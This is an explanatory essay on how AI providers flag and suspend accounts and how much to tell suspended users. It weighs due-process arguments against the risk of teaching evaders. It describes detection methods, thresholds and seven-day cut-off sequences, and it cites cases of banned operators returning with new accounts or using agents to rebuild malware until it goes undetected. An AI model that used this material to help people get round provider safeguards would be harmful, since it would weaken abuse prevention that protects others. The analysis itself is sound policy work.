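# Telling suspended AI users why they were flagged without helping others evade detection

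## What suspended users are told and how accounts get flagged

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, set rules for their use and suspend or ban users who break them. Users normally learn of this from an email or a message at login. People disagree about how much that notice should explain. A specific reason helps wrongly flagged users contest the decision, and it helps honest users who did break a rule stop doing so. It may also help evaders, meaning people who intend to keep breaking the rules and want to know what to change to avoid detection.

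In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Sungat wrote as a software developer in Kazakhstan who paid for both ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI deactivated Sungat's "organization", its term for the account that holds API access, on 30 March 2026. Sungat said OpenAI did not specify in the notification which policy was at issue. Sungat appealed and answered an AI support agent's questions. In less than 24 hours, OpenAI rejected the appeal in generic terms and said it would consider no further appeals. A moderator then explained that appeals depend on account-specific information, which nobody can safely review in public, and closed the thread.

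Outsiders can't tell from this whether Sungat broke a rule. The notice gave Sungat nothing to argue against if the suspension was a mistake. It also wouldn't have revealed how OpenAI found out if the account had been sending phishing emails.

### How an account comes to be suspended

Users and providers often confuse the rule, the trigger and the detection signal. The rule is what the provider forbids, such as using the model to attack computer systems. The trigger is the behaviour that caused the flag, such as asking for a script that tries thousands of passwords on a login page. The detection signal is the measurement the provider's system used to detect that behaviour, such as a high score from software that rates requests for risk. A flag marks an account or message that may have broken a rule, and it can be wrong. A security tester might ask for the same script to test an employer's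 own website, and the request would probably still score high.

Detection starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among the company's tools. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, usually by estimating how likely each item is to belong to one. OpenAI offers developers a public classifier whose categories include harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company runs an internal version on users' prompts, the model's answers and uploaded files. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that are copies of Claude with special instructions or extra training. The company can run several at once during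 a conversation, each checking for one type of harm.

For images of child sexual abuse, providers also use a more exact method called hash matching. A program computes a short string of characters, or hash, from each uploaded file, and the provider compares it with the hashes of known illegal images without keeping the images themselves. Anthropic does this for uploaded images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes matching against a library vetted by Thorn, an organisation that builds child-protection software, and using a Thorn classifier for material that is not yet in any database. A match with a vetted library is good evidence about the file, but a classifier score is an estimate that depends heavily on context the classifier may lack.

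Other signals concern the account more than what the user typed. Anthropic bans accounts created from countries it does not serve. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert* warns that sharing an account may set off an alert, and asks users who contact support about one to mention their device, their browser and any VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop that user from opening new ones. A shared payment card could link those accounts, though OpenAI does not mention cards where it describes this practice.

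A single flag often leads to no action, because providers set thresholds, the scores or counts at which signals trigger enforcement. The clearest public description is OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers developers who use the API. It explains that OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Anthropic likewise bases its warnings to API customers on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole account. For ChatGPT, OpenAI also looks for patterns within a long conversation or across several, because one message may seem harmless by itself. When such a pattern triggers enforcement, no single prompt would explain the decision.

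Human reviewers check at least some of the cases that software flags. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may find a violation, pass the case on for closer review, or dismiss it. OpenAI says it uses reviewers because automated systems can pick up a sign of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. It is less clear how much human review takes place before API customers are cut off, because OpenAI mentions no reviewer in its description of the seven-day sequence. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* does promise human review and warnings before the company revokes a single end user's access for suspicious cyber activity, and it acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security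 research.

OpenAI says it typically responds to violations by individual users with a warning or a blocked answer, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances". OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists the severity of the violation and any earlier violations among the factors it weighs. For child abuse material, however, OpenAI's child safety team bans the account at once and reports every instance, including requests, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

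When people use an OpenAI model through another company's app, the developer can attach a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one end user, to each request. OpenAI can then block that person without blocking the rest of the app, but it says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". OpenAI lets developers route warnings and deactivation notices about an identifier to their own support staff, so what the end user learns may depend on the developer.

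OpenAI includes an appeal link in its emails, and OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of ten business days for reviewing appeals and complaints, with more time for complex ones. Anthropic's banned users must sign in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. Google's *Your account is disabled* allows two appeals for some violations, the second with additional information. OpenAI asks people who appeal a warning or a closure to explain why they think the decision was a mistake, which is difficult if they don't know what the decision was about.

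### Five levels of detail

Providers can choose how much to disclose, from nothing to the workings of the whole system. The table shows five levels of detail, using an invented notice to the security tester mentioned above. Each line adds to the one before it.

| Level of detail | What the provider discloses | Line from the invented notice |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What it did to the account | "We have suspended your account for seven days." |
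| Rule | Which policy it believes the user broke | "You broke our rule against cyber abuse." |
| Conduct | What the user did, and when | "On 3 November you asked for a script that tries stolen passwords on a login page." |
| Detection signal | How its system noticed | "Our cybersecurity classifier rated that request and eleven others as high risk." |
| Threshold | How much it takes to cause an enforcement action | "We suspend any account with ten high-risk requests in seven days." |

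The line about conduct describes what triggered the flag. It is the first line that would let the tester reply usefully, for example with a contract showing permission to attack the site. It covers only the tester's own actions, though someone who sends hundreds of messages a week may not know which ones counted. The lines about the signal and the threshold describe the provider's detection system, which users ordinarily have no way of knowing about.

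In practice the levels are not always easy to separate. Suppose Anthropic tells a user that it closed their account because they created it from an unsupported country. This explains the rule and the conduct, but it also reveals that Anthropic has some way of working out where the user was. If a provider identifies the one uploaded image that led to a ban, the recipient may infer that this image is in the database and that others are not. The levels are easier to separate when a classifier flags a request, because the provider can quote the request without disclosing the score. When the trigger is a pattern over several weeks, somebody would have to summarise it, and a summary detailed enough for the user to answer may come close to describing the signal.

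Publicly describing a detection method is also different from telling a user that it flagged their account. OpenAI has said publicly that it matches uploads against known images, but a user whose account was closed may never learn whether such a match was the reason.

### What providers promise and what users report

SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which runs the Grok chatbot, promises to tell suspended users less than any other large American provider does. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) allows it to suspend or delete an account "at any time without notice" if it determines, at its sole discretion, that the user broke its rules or could cause harm. Users can appeal by email. These terms fall short even of the action level, although the company may well send notices that its terms don't require, and separate terms apply in part to users in Europe. The Chinese assistant Kimi also explains little.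 Under the question of why an account was suspended, its *Account suspension & appeals* lists the actions the platform can take and an address for appeals.

Anthropic's support page lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, account creation from an unsupported location, and violations of its terms of service. Anthropic does not commit to telling banned users which ground applied or which part of the usage policy they violated. Banned users can delete their accounts and, with some restrictions, export their data. If a user's own account is in good standing but Anthropic has paused their organisation for "unusual activity", they will see a notice of the pause after logging in, next to a button for requesting a review. Going by the published text, Anthropic tells users only what action it has taken, though its actual notices may include more detail.

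OpenAI's help page of November 2026 treats account warnings, temporary safety suspensions and permanent closures as separate measures, and directs users to their notification for "the reason and next steps". It refers users to separate guidance for suspensions over violence and over child abuse material. OpenAI does not say how specific the reason will be, but it asks people who receive a warning to review "any policies identified in your notification", which suggests that the reason is usually the name of a rule. The promise of a reason appears to be fairly new. In June 2026, OpenAI's equivalent page listed possible grounds for deactivation, from scams to failed identity checks, without stating that users would be told in their notice which one applied. It is unclear whether the notices themselves also changed.

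Google and Meta also seem to tell suspended users only which rule they broke, but there is less evidence about their AI products. Google tells people who lose their entire Google Account that they will get an explanation when they try to sign in, and it lists common reasons such as spam, malware and impersonation. Losing access to Gemini, its AI assistant, is a separate matter, and ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, records a clause that lets Google suspend access to the Gemini apps "at any time". Meta shows developers of apps on its platform which of its terms and policies each app violated. According to a complaint in the *Public Comments Portal* of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta links ordinary Facebook and Instagram users to the relevant section of its guidelines but does not identify the post or chat message at fault. None of this shows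 what Meta tells people it bars from its AI assistant.

Users report that many notices name, at most, the rule they were said to have broken. In *Account Deactivated*, a ChatGPT user whose account OpenAI closed on 9 July 2026 says the email mentioned only activity not permitted under the company's policies. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email* describes a warning that gave a category but didn't indicate which request had caused it. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes appealing such a warning and explaining the whole project. OpenAI's reply reportedly identified neither the prompt nor the part of the policy concerned, and gave no advice on what to avoid in future.

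OpenAI support was even blunter in a 2025 reply to Portocarrero, who had asked for an example of the misuse behind a warning in order to comply with the company's policies. The reply, as Portocarrero quoted it on the forum, upheld the warning after a "careful" review, gave no example and ruled out further appeals. The wording was made public by Portocarrero, not OpenAI, but it closely resembles the refusal Sungat described a year later.

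Customers of other companies report similar messages. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, quoted an error message from Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft resells OpenAI's models. The message cited behaviour that "may violate our content policy" and linked to the policy as a whole. Alvarez could only suggest that medical students on the platform had uploaded study material with explicit anatomical terms. *Appeal* quotes a message to a Gemini user that cited only a violation of the terms of service. After reading other users' posts, this user concluded that the cause was probably a third-party tool that had connected to Gemini through a login route of Google's own software, apologised for using it, and began taking corrective steps. The guess may have been correct, but if it was wrong, the user apologised for something that had not caused the problem.

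All these reports are one-sided. The users chose what to quote, some may have known what they had done, and the providers did not respond to the substance of the complaints. Users who received a clear explanation also have little reason to post about it. The reports are therefore decent evidence that providers send notices that neither cite a rule nor describe what the user did, but they don't show how often this happens. Several also predate OpenAI's November page. Still, OpenAI's published promise, read literally, is compatible with nearly everything that recipients of the "cyber abuse" warnings complain about, since naming a category gives a reason of sorts.

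No provider discussed here commits to including the detection signal or the threshold in an individual notice. OpenAI does publish some information about both. It tells developers that the period before a cut-off is usually seven days, and that the error code `cyber_policy` means a cybersecurity safeguard stopped the request. It does not say how many suspicious requests lead to a cut-off, referring only to "defined thresholds".

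OpenAI also appears to have changed how much it tells users during 2026. In late June, an OpenAI help page explained why some cybersecurity and biology requests were going through additional safety checks, which delay an answer and can block it. The cause could be the content of the current request or a high volume of recent requests that automated systems had rated as potentially risky. In the second case, the checks could run on every request from the account, whatever its subject, and new risky activity would prolong them. By the end of July, the page, titled *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer contained that explanation, though it still suggested next steps such as narrowing the request and leaving out unnecessary exploit details. OpenAI gave no reason on the page for the cut. It may have wanted to keep evaders from learning how the checks accumulate,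 or it may simply have shortened the text when it extended the checks to ChatGPT.

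## The case for telling users what they did

Advocates of giving users detailed reasons argue that this helps wrongly flagged users appeal and honest users comply. They also argue that having to explain a decision exposes a provider's own errors and biases, and that people whose work depends on an account deserve an explanation when they lose it. Advocates first made these arguments about government decisions and later applied them to internet companies.

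### Answering the accusation

The US Constitution bars the government from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In the 1970s American courts extended this protection to people losing welfare benefits, public jobs and places at school, and then had to decide how much process each group was due. "Some Kind of Hearing", a 1975 law review article by the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly, lists the elements of a fair hearing roughly in order of importance. An unbiased decision-maker comes first, followed by notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it, then a chance to argue against it, with the right to a lawyer lower on the list.

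Notice ranks so high because the chance to argue is little use without it. In June 2026 a computer science student, Kanon0917, had to appeal a suspension by OpenAI without knowing the grounds for it. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, the student denied using automation, misusing the API, sharing the account or making a "shady payment", and added that any changes of IP address came from moving between a laboratory network and a personal one. The student was answering every accusation that came to mind. If OpenAI had acted on a single conversation, none of these answers would have helped a reviewer decide whether the company had misread it.

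SMEX, a digital rights group for West Asia and North Africa that runs a helpdesk, has heard about a similar problem from Instagram users. It told Meta's Oversight Board in a comment that several people with suspended accounts could not open the "Account status" page, where Instagram shows users what it has flagged or removed. They didn't know what the issue was, so they couldn't appeal.

The Santa Clara Principles, which a group of advocacy organisations and academics published in 2018, apply the idea of notice to online platforms. Under the Principles, a company that removes a post or suspends an account should identify the content at issue, cite the specific clause the user broke, explain how it detected the content, and describe how to appeal. This covers the action, the rule and the conduct. For the detection signal, the company need only give the general source, such as an automated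 system or another user's complaint, so it could comply without disclosing a classifier's score.

SMEX reminded the Board that Meta had endorsed the Principles in 2018. The Principles are the best-known statement of the case for giving reasons, but their 2021 revision lets companies make exceptions to notice, such as for spam, phishing and malware, if their published rules set out those exceptions.

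### A ban for "cyber abuse"

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who posts on X as log4j. Log4j had been using OpenAI's services to reverse engineer a 2025 Samsung television (working out how its software functions without the source code) and had described the work online two days earlier. OpenAI's vague notice cited its terms and the "Cyber Abuse" part of its usage policies. Log4j also lost about $500 in credit. The fullest account of what followed is *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan).

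The researcher, log4j, publicly denied the general charge, saying they had used the account only to reverse engineer their own devices locally, never to find vulnerabilities or write exploits. But log4j had no way to dispute any particular request, for instance by showing that code OpenAI took for an attack was part of the television's own software. Even the connection with the television was a guess. The timing made it reasonable, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

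Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that several other users had received warnings or restrictions after asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. On 26 October Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied to the complaints on X, calling the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and saying that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. On 3 November, 11 days after the ban, log4j posted an email in which OpenAI apologised, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access. According to 新智元, the email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy, so log4j did not learn what had gone wrong.

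Publicity probably helped. Gogineni's reply came on the day Eric S. Raymond, a well-known open-source programmer, attacked the AI companies' security policies, and by then the ban had caused an argument among developers. But it is not known whether log4j also appealed, and OpenAI may have found the mistake through an ordinary review or while repairing its classifier. Publicity did give log4j a public statement from an OpenAI employee about what the rule allowed, which the notice had not provided.

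Most users can't count on this. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab editorial team, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking user who reported losing a four-year-old account on 12 October after trying the same kind of work. According to the article, as of 10 November OpenAI had not said how many accounts were affected or whether it would restore them.

### Learning what to stop doing

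Many suspended users did break a rule, and some would comply if they knew which action broke it. The security tester in the invented notice might not realise that OpenAI counts a password-guessing script as abuse even when the target is an employer's site. If told about the script, the tester could use other tools for that part of the job and keep the account.

A vague notice can also make people stop doing things the provider allows. If Gogineni described OpenAI's policy correctly, a user who received a "cyber abuse" warning after reverse engineering a television didn't need to give up reverse engineering, but would naturally think they did. VPNLab also mentioned a developer who reported getting such a warning on 2 November after Codex did a security review of the developer's own code. That developer could stop reviewing code for security flaws, which would make the software less safe, or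 carry on and risk a ban. A sentence identifying the request that triggered the warning would have limited that choice to similar requests.

The argument only works for users who want to follow the rules, and a provider often can't tell which users those are from a first flag. It's also unclear how many of them change their behaviour after reading why they were flagged, and researchers have studied this mainly on social media.

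### Finding the provider's own mistakes

Friendly also valued written reasons for their effect on the people who have to write them. He thought that having to justify a decision strongly protected against wrong ones and helped officials in the same agency decide similar cases the same way.

Danielle Citron, a law professor, extended this to software in "Technological Due Process" (2008), an article about American agencies that had handed decisions to computers. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system that determined who received public benefits. Citron argued that people can't challenge such errors if the system keeps no record of the rules and facts behind each decision. She wanted agencies to build in audit trails. She also wanted officials to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output, because people tend to trust automated answers too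 readily.

An AI provider that had to describe the conduct behind every suspension would need to keep a similar record, and would have to notice when it had no conduct to record. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended some ChatGPT users by mistake. On its status page, the company blamed "an issue" without giving the cause or the number of accounts. If the issue was a technical fault unrelated to anything the users had typed, a system that required every suspension notice to cite a message might have stopped the suspensions before they took effect.

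OpenAI quickly found this mistake without such a system. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) records two hours and 42 minutes between the start of the investigation and its resolution. When many paying customers lose access at once, a company will soon hear about it. Giving reasons would matter more for mistakes that affect a few people at a time, and for people who can't tell whether a known mistake affected them.

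Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, was in the second position. Madbaron lost an account in early June, appealed immediately and was refused. When OpenAI restored the wrongly suspended accounts, Madbaron concluded that people who had waited got their accounts back, while those who had appealed early were left with a final decision. OpenAI's support staff first advised requesting an individual review, then said that this ban had come a day before the mass suspensions, that a specialised team had reviewed it manually, and that support could not reopen it. Madbaron may well have broken a rule, but nobody in the thread named one. A stated reason would have distinguished this ban from the mistaken ones at the start.

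A paying subscriber whose account OpenAI suspended on 25 June faced the same uncertainty. The subscriber wrote in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions* that every appeal had brought an automated refusal with no specific reason. Also on 25 June, OpenAI admitted to a fault in its subscriptions in *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), but did not admit to wrongful suspensions. The subscriber could not tell whether the fault and the suspension were connected.

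In November, many more users reported sudden bans, including some who paid $200 a month. According to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business news site 每经网, OpenAI's support account directed them to the appeal process without explaining the cause, and the company did not publish the total number of bans. Outsiders had no good way of knowing whether OpenAI had made another mistake or caught a large group of people breaking its rules.

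Bias is harder to find than a fault because users would have to compare many notices to see it. SMEX, an advocacy group, told the Oversight Board that Meta had repeatedly suspended activists and women reporting on violence against minorities in Syria, while leaving up accounts that incited such violence. The group chose these examples, and they don't establish a pattern by themselves. Testing the claim would require knowing which post and which rule led to each suspension. The people who had trouble with reverse engineering made this kind of comparison by pooling their guesses online, and an OpenAI engineer then acknowledged a problem. Published statistics or an outside audit might uncover bias more reliably than individual notices, but they wouldn't show whether the provider had treated a particular user unfairly.

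### Weighing what a ban costs

The argument from dependence starts with how much suspended users can lose. In *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, a customer who had used OpenAI's models since before ChatGPT described losing ChatGPT, Codex, a personal subscription and years of conversations overnight after OpenAI terminated an account connected to the customer's company. Kanon0917 could no longer read the outlines and data analysis for a paper in progress. The developer who posted *False Positive Account Deactivation* said the ban had halted production work, and that OpenAI's notice contained no appeal link, only an instruction to contact the help centre. These reports come from the users themselves, but the losses they describe are what one would expect when people lose access to a service where they keep their work.

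American law has a standard way of deciding how much procedure a loss of a given size calls for. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which George Eldridge argued that the government should have held a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it
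- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The Court gave no formula, but the test resembles a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a provider suspends 10,000 accounts in a month, 300 of them by mistake, and that describing the conduct in each notice would let 100 more of those 300 users win their appeals. The provider would weigh the harm of leaving those 100 people suspended against the cost of writing 10,000 longer notices and the harm from whatever evaders learned from the 9,700 notices sent to correctly suspended users. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor substitute because it depends on who appeals and how carefully the provider reviews each case.

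The private interest in an AI account varies a great deal. Somebody who uses a chatbot for recipes can switch to another in a minute, while a developer whose product runs on one provider's API may lose a business. A permanent ban also does more harm than a week's suspension. The Supreme Court considered disability benefits less vital than welfare payments, which go to people with almost no other income, and most AI accounts would rank below both.

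The safeguard's value depends on what the user knows that the provider doesn't. It is high for the security tester, who can produce a contract, and for log4j, who owned the television. It is much lower when an uploaded file matches a known image of child abuse, although the user might still show that someone else had taken over the account.

As for the provider's interest, explaining a single flagged request should take little administrative work, and explaining a pattern should take more because somebody has to summarise it. Most providers are more concerned about evasion, which an agency deciding on disability benefits hardly has to consider.

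The Court ruled against Eldridge, holding that the government could stop his benefits before giving him a hearing. But under the procedure it approved, he had already received a letter that gave the reasons for the proposed decision and invited him to send more information. Advocates who want suspension notices to describe the user's conduct are asking for something close to that letter, and much less than the hearing the Court refused.

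### The Oversight Board's decision

The Oversight Board took up these questions in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first review of a permanent account ban, published on 4 June. In 2025, Meta disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, and it later referred the decision to the Board. The user had twice posted a picture of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Other posts included a sexual insult against her and an anti-gay slur against politicians. Meta found the bullseye posts only after the journalist had complained twice through employees she knew.

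The Board upheld the ban. It considered the two pictures credible threats to shoot the journalist and an encouragement to others to do so, and it concluded that no milder measure would have kept her safe. It also considered the user's record. Meta had restricted the account's live broadcasting ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Each violation would have triggered a message that linked to the relevant policy and warned against further breaches, but the user kept breaking the rules. The Board still criticised Meta for acting late on several of the posts, because earlier penalties might have given the user more chances to understand what was wrong and correct it.

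More than 750 people and organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms. Most were from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or believed the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted none. These users knew which rule Meta said they had broken, but not which post or message it was referring to. Others reported that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. Because the commenters chose to write in, and the Board called many of their experiences anecdotal, the number of comments is evidence of widespread frustration but doesn't show how often Meta disabled accounts by mistake.

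The Oversight Board drew principles from the case for Meta and other platforms, including that companies should respect "users' right to detailed reasons for account disablement". Under these principles, a company should tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, how to appeal, and whether automation or a government request played a part. Users should have a dashboard showing their past violations, be able to read the reasons even after a permanent ban, and be able to respond in writing. A company should not simply run an appeal through the same automated process again. The Board did not expressly require a notice to identify the offending post, though a useful record of past violations would presumably do so. It also did not ask companies to disclose the detection signal, beyond saying whether automation played a part.

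The Oversight Board went further on thresholds than any AI provider has. It wants companies to publish how many strikes lead to each penalty, including a permanent ban. The Board had found that one of Meta's pages set a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another at ten. A strike is a violation the platform has already identified, so publishing the number doesn't reveal how to avoid detection. But it does let users calculate how many violations they can commit before their account is banned.

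The Board did not discuss the risk that people might use the reasons to get around enforcement, and it made no exception for such people, so its principles leave open what a platform should do about them. The principles are also not binding. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued no formal recommendations, and according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, it was unclear whether Meta planned any substantial changes. Meta answered the Board's questions during the case but does not appear to have replied publicly to the principles.

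### Whether a private company owes due process

Friendly and Citron were writing about governments. One objection is that OpenAI and Meta are private companies, and the Constitution doesn't require them to give anyone a hearing. Users accept the terms when they sign up, and a company may choose its customers. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that YouTube, despite its large audience, is not bound by the First Amendment's protection of speech because it is not part of the state.

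Advocates of giving users reasons mostly accept this as a description of constitutional law. SMEX and the Board rely instead on the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate. That responsibility is not legally binding by itself.

The more practical reply is that people who can't easily leave need protection from arbitrary decisions, whoever makes them. Courts have sometimes agreed. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), an insurer had dropped a doctor from its list of preferred physicians under a contract that let it do so without cause. The California Supreme Court held that the insurer owed the doctor a fair procedure if it was so powerful that removal would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise. This duty came from judge-made law rather than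 the Constitution, and the contract could not remove it.

A single AI provider probably doesn't have that much power over most of its users. Koebler found some reverse engineers moving away from the big companies' models after the bans. Matt Brown, a security researcher whom VPNLab cited, was buying hardware to run models himself. But running models locally takes a powerful computer and some skill. Switching to another large provider might not have helped either, because users of Anthropic's Claude were reporting refusals for the same work. A banned user may also be unable to return under a new account, since OpenAI tries to prevent that.

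The reply that users depend on their provider is therefore persuasive for developers who have built a product on one provider's models and for people whose work all the leading providers restrict, but weaker for everyone else. A provider could also repair part of the damage without explaining the ban, by refunding unused credit and letting banned users download their conversations, as Anthropic does with some restrictions. That would have returned log4j's $500 and Kanon0917's research notes, but it would not have helped either of them show that the ban was a mistake.

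## The case for withholding what triggered a suspension

A notice detailed enough to help log4j or Kanon0917 would give the same details to someone who had broken the rules on purpose. Cory Doctorow (2022), in *Como is Infosec* ("como" is short for content moderation), argued that platforms should disclose their rules and enforcement methods anyway. Alec Muffett, in *Abuse Prevention is Tradecraft*, called this "extraordinarily ill-advised". Muffett had worked on Facebook's Site Integrity team, where he wrote software that supplied signals for detecting abuse. He argued that "some reticence about how abuse-prevention operates, helps maintain value of those mechanisms".

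Muffett wanted to keep the detection signal from users, which is less secrecy than most AI providers practise. He pointed out that Facebook publishes its rules at great length, and he agreed that losing an account without explanation is a pain. He also described the 2018 Santa Clara Principles, which ask companies to identify the offending content, as a checklist for being fair to users.

### Signals that work only while they are secret

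Muffett compared detection signals to "tells" in poker, the small habits that give away a player's hand. If you notice that an opponent touches his ear whenever he bluffs, you can win money from him all evening, unless you tell him. Then he'll stop, and you'll have to find another habit, if he has one. In abuse detection, a tell might be a trait that the accounts in a scam network share and ordinary accounts lack. The scammers leave it in place because they don't know about it, and the provider can't undo the disclosure once they find out.

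Muffett added that detection combines many such signals and seldom relies on a single yes-or-no test. Losing one signal would therefore weaken a system without breaking it. But an honest explanation of a flag might have to list several signals, and the provider could then lose them all at once.

A recent case offers some evidence that people correct mistakes that others expose. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) pointed out that the institute's website had credited an article on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. Two days later, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the website now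 named Kate Hooper, one of the real authors. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank, and OpenAI could not determine its relationship to the people in Russia. Still, whoever ran the website had probably read OpenAI's post and fixed the mistake.

A Russian operation called "Stop News" also changed its behaviour after publicity. When OpenAI first exposed the operation in October 2024, it remarked on how many AI-generated images the operators used. The operators later returned and mostly generated text, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign influence online, found that the use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators may have been reacting to the reports, but losing their accounts could also explain the change.

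Hackers can now make such adjustments quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which the company linked to Russian espionage, that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until none did. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers can, at least in theory, get past a new detection faster than defenders can deploy one. But the agents needed to know only that the malware had been detected, and suspended users likewise know they were caught, whatever reason the notice gives.

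### Who is among the banned

One person or company can hold thousands of accounts, so the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how many people a provider has banned. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, a subset of all its bans. Anthropic attributed about six times as many fraudulent accounts, nearly 5,000, to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had allegedly used them to collect Claude's written reasoning to train its own models. Anthropic also linked 5,380 accounts to Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and found one person in Bangladesh rotating through 29 accounts to mass-produce fake political news.

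OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks by October 2025 (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Some networks resemble ordinary businesses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that had a "Lead Generation" department and a "Reception Team" and was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

Several of these groups came back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The operator regained access "within days", and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots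 posts about Kenyan politics.

OpenAI reported no return by the Burke Institute accounts or by a scam network it described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). It took steps to make it harder for the scam network to regain access, but outsiders can't tell whether those steps worked or the network returned unnoticed.

These groups also write down what they learn. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people at a Chinese technology company who used ChatGPT to polish internal reports on how Facebook detects and removes accounts. The reports recommended keeping backup accounts. Another user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of one campaign's social media accounts within days. In a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader, a Russian speaker used ChatGPT to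 translate operating instructions, apparently for a colleague of a user in Pakistan. If one member of such a group received a detailed suspension notice, its contents could easily end up in the group's next set of instructions.

None of these reports gives the share of banned accounts that belong to repeat operators, and Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse". The reports also don't show that anyone used a suspension notice to get back in. The virology platform's operator apparently needed only new accounts. Keeping signals secret doesn't prevent that kind of return, but it may help the provider notice it. Anthropic expected the person in Bangladesh to try again, so it built new detections around the operation's habits.

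### How one notice can reach every operator

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider bans 10,000 accounts in a month. Fifty repeat operators hold 9,500 of them, an average of 190 each. Another 400 belong to 400 people who each broke a rule using their only account. The remaining 100 belong to 100 other people whom the provider banned by mistake.

The 10,000 banned accounts belong to only 550 people or groups, and 100 of those, or 18%, did nothing wrong. A provider that counts accounts instead would find that mistakes make up 1% of the bans, and might conclude that explanations would mostly help abusers.

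Neither percentage is a good measure of the risk of disclosing a signal, because one posted notice is enough to inform all fifty operators. Suppose the provider can recognise the operators and sends a full explanation, including the signal, only to the other 500 users. If each has a 1% chance of posting the notice where an operator will see it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Even if the provider could send it to only the 100 users it had banned by mistake, the chance would be 63%. Suspended users do post their notices, as the complaints on OpenAI's forum show, often because they want help.

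The harm therefore depends mainly on what the notice discloses. If it names the trait the provider uses to link accounts, every operator can change that trait, and the provider may lose its best way of finding most of the 9,500. If it quotes one user's request for a script that tries stolen passwords, the operators learn only that the provider flags such requests, which they had probably guessed. Describing conduct still carries some risk, because an operator who received 190 such descriptions could compare them and perhaps work out what had exposed the accounts.

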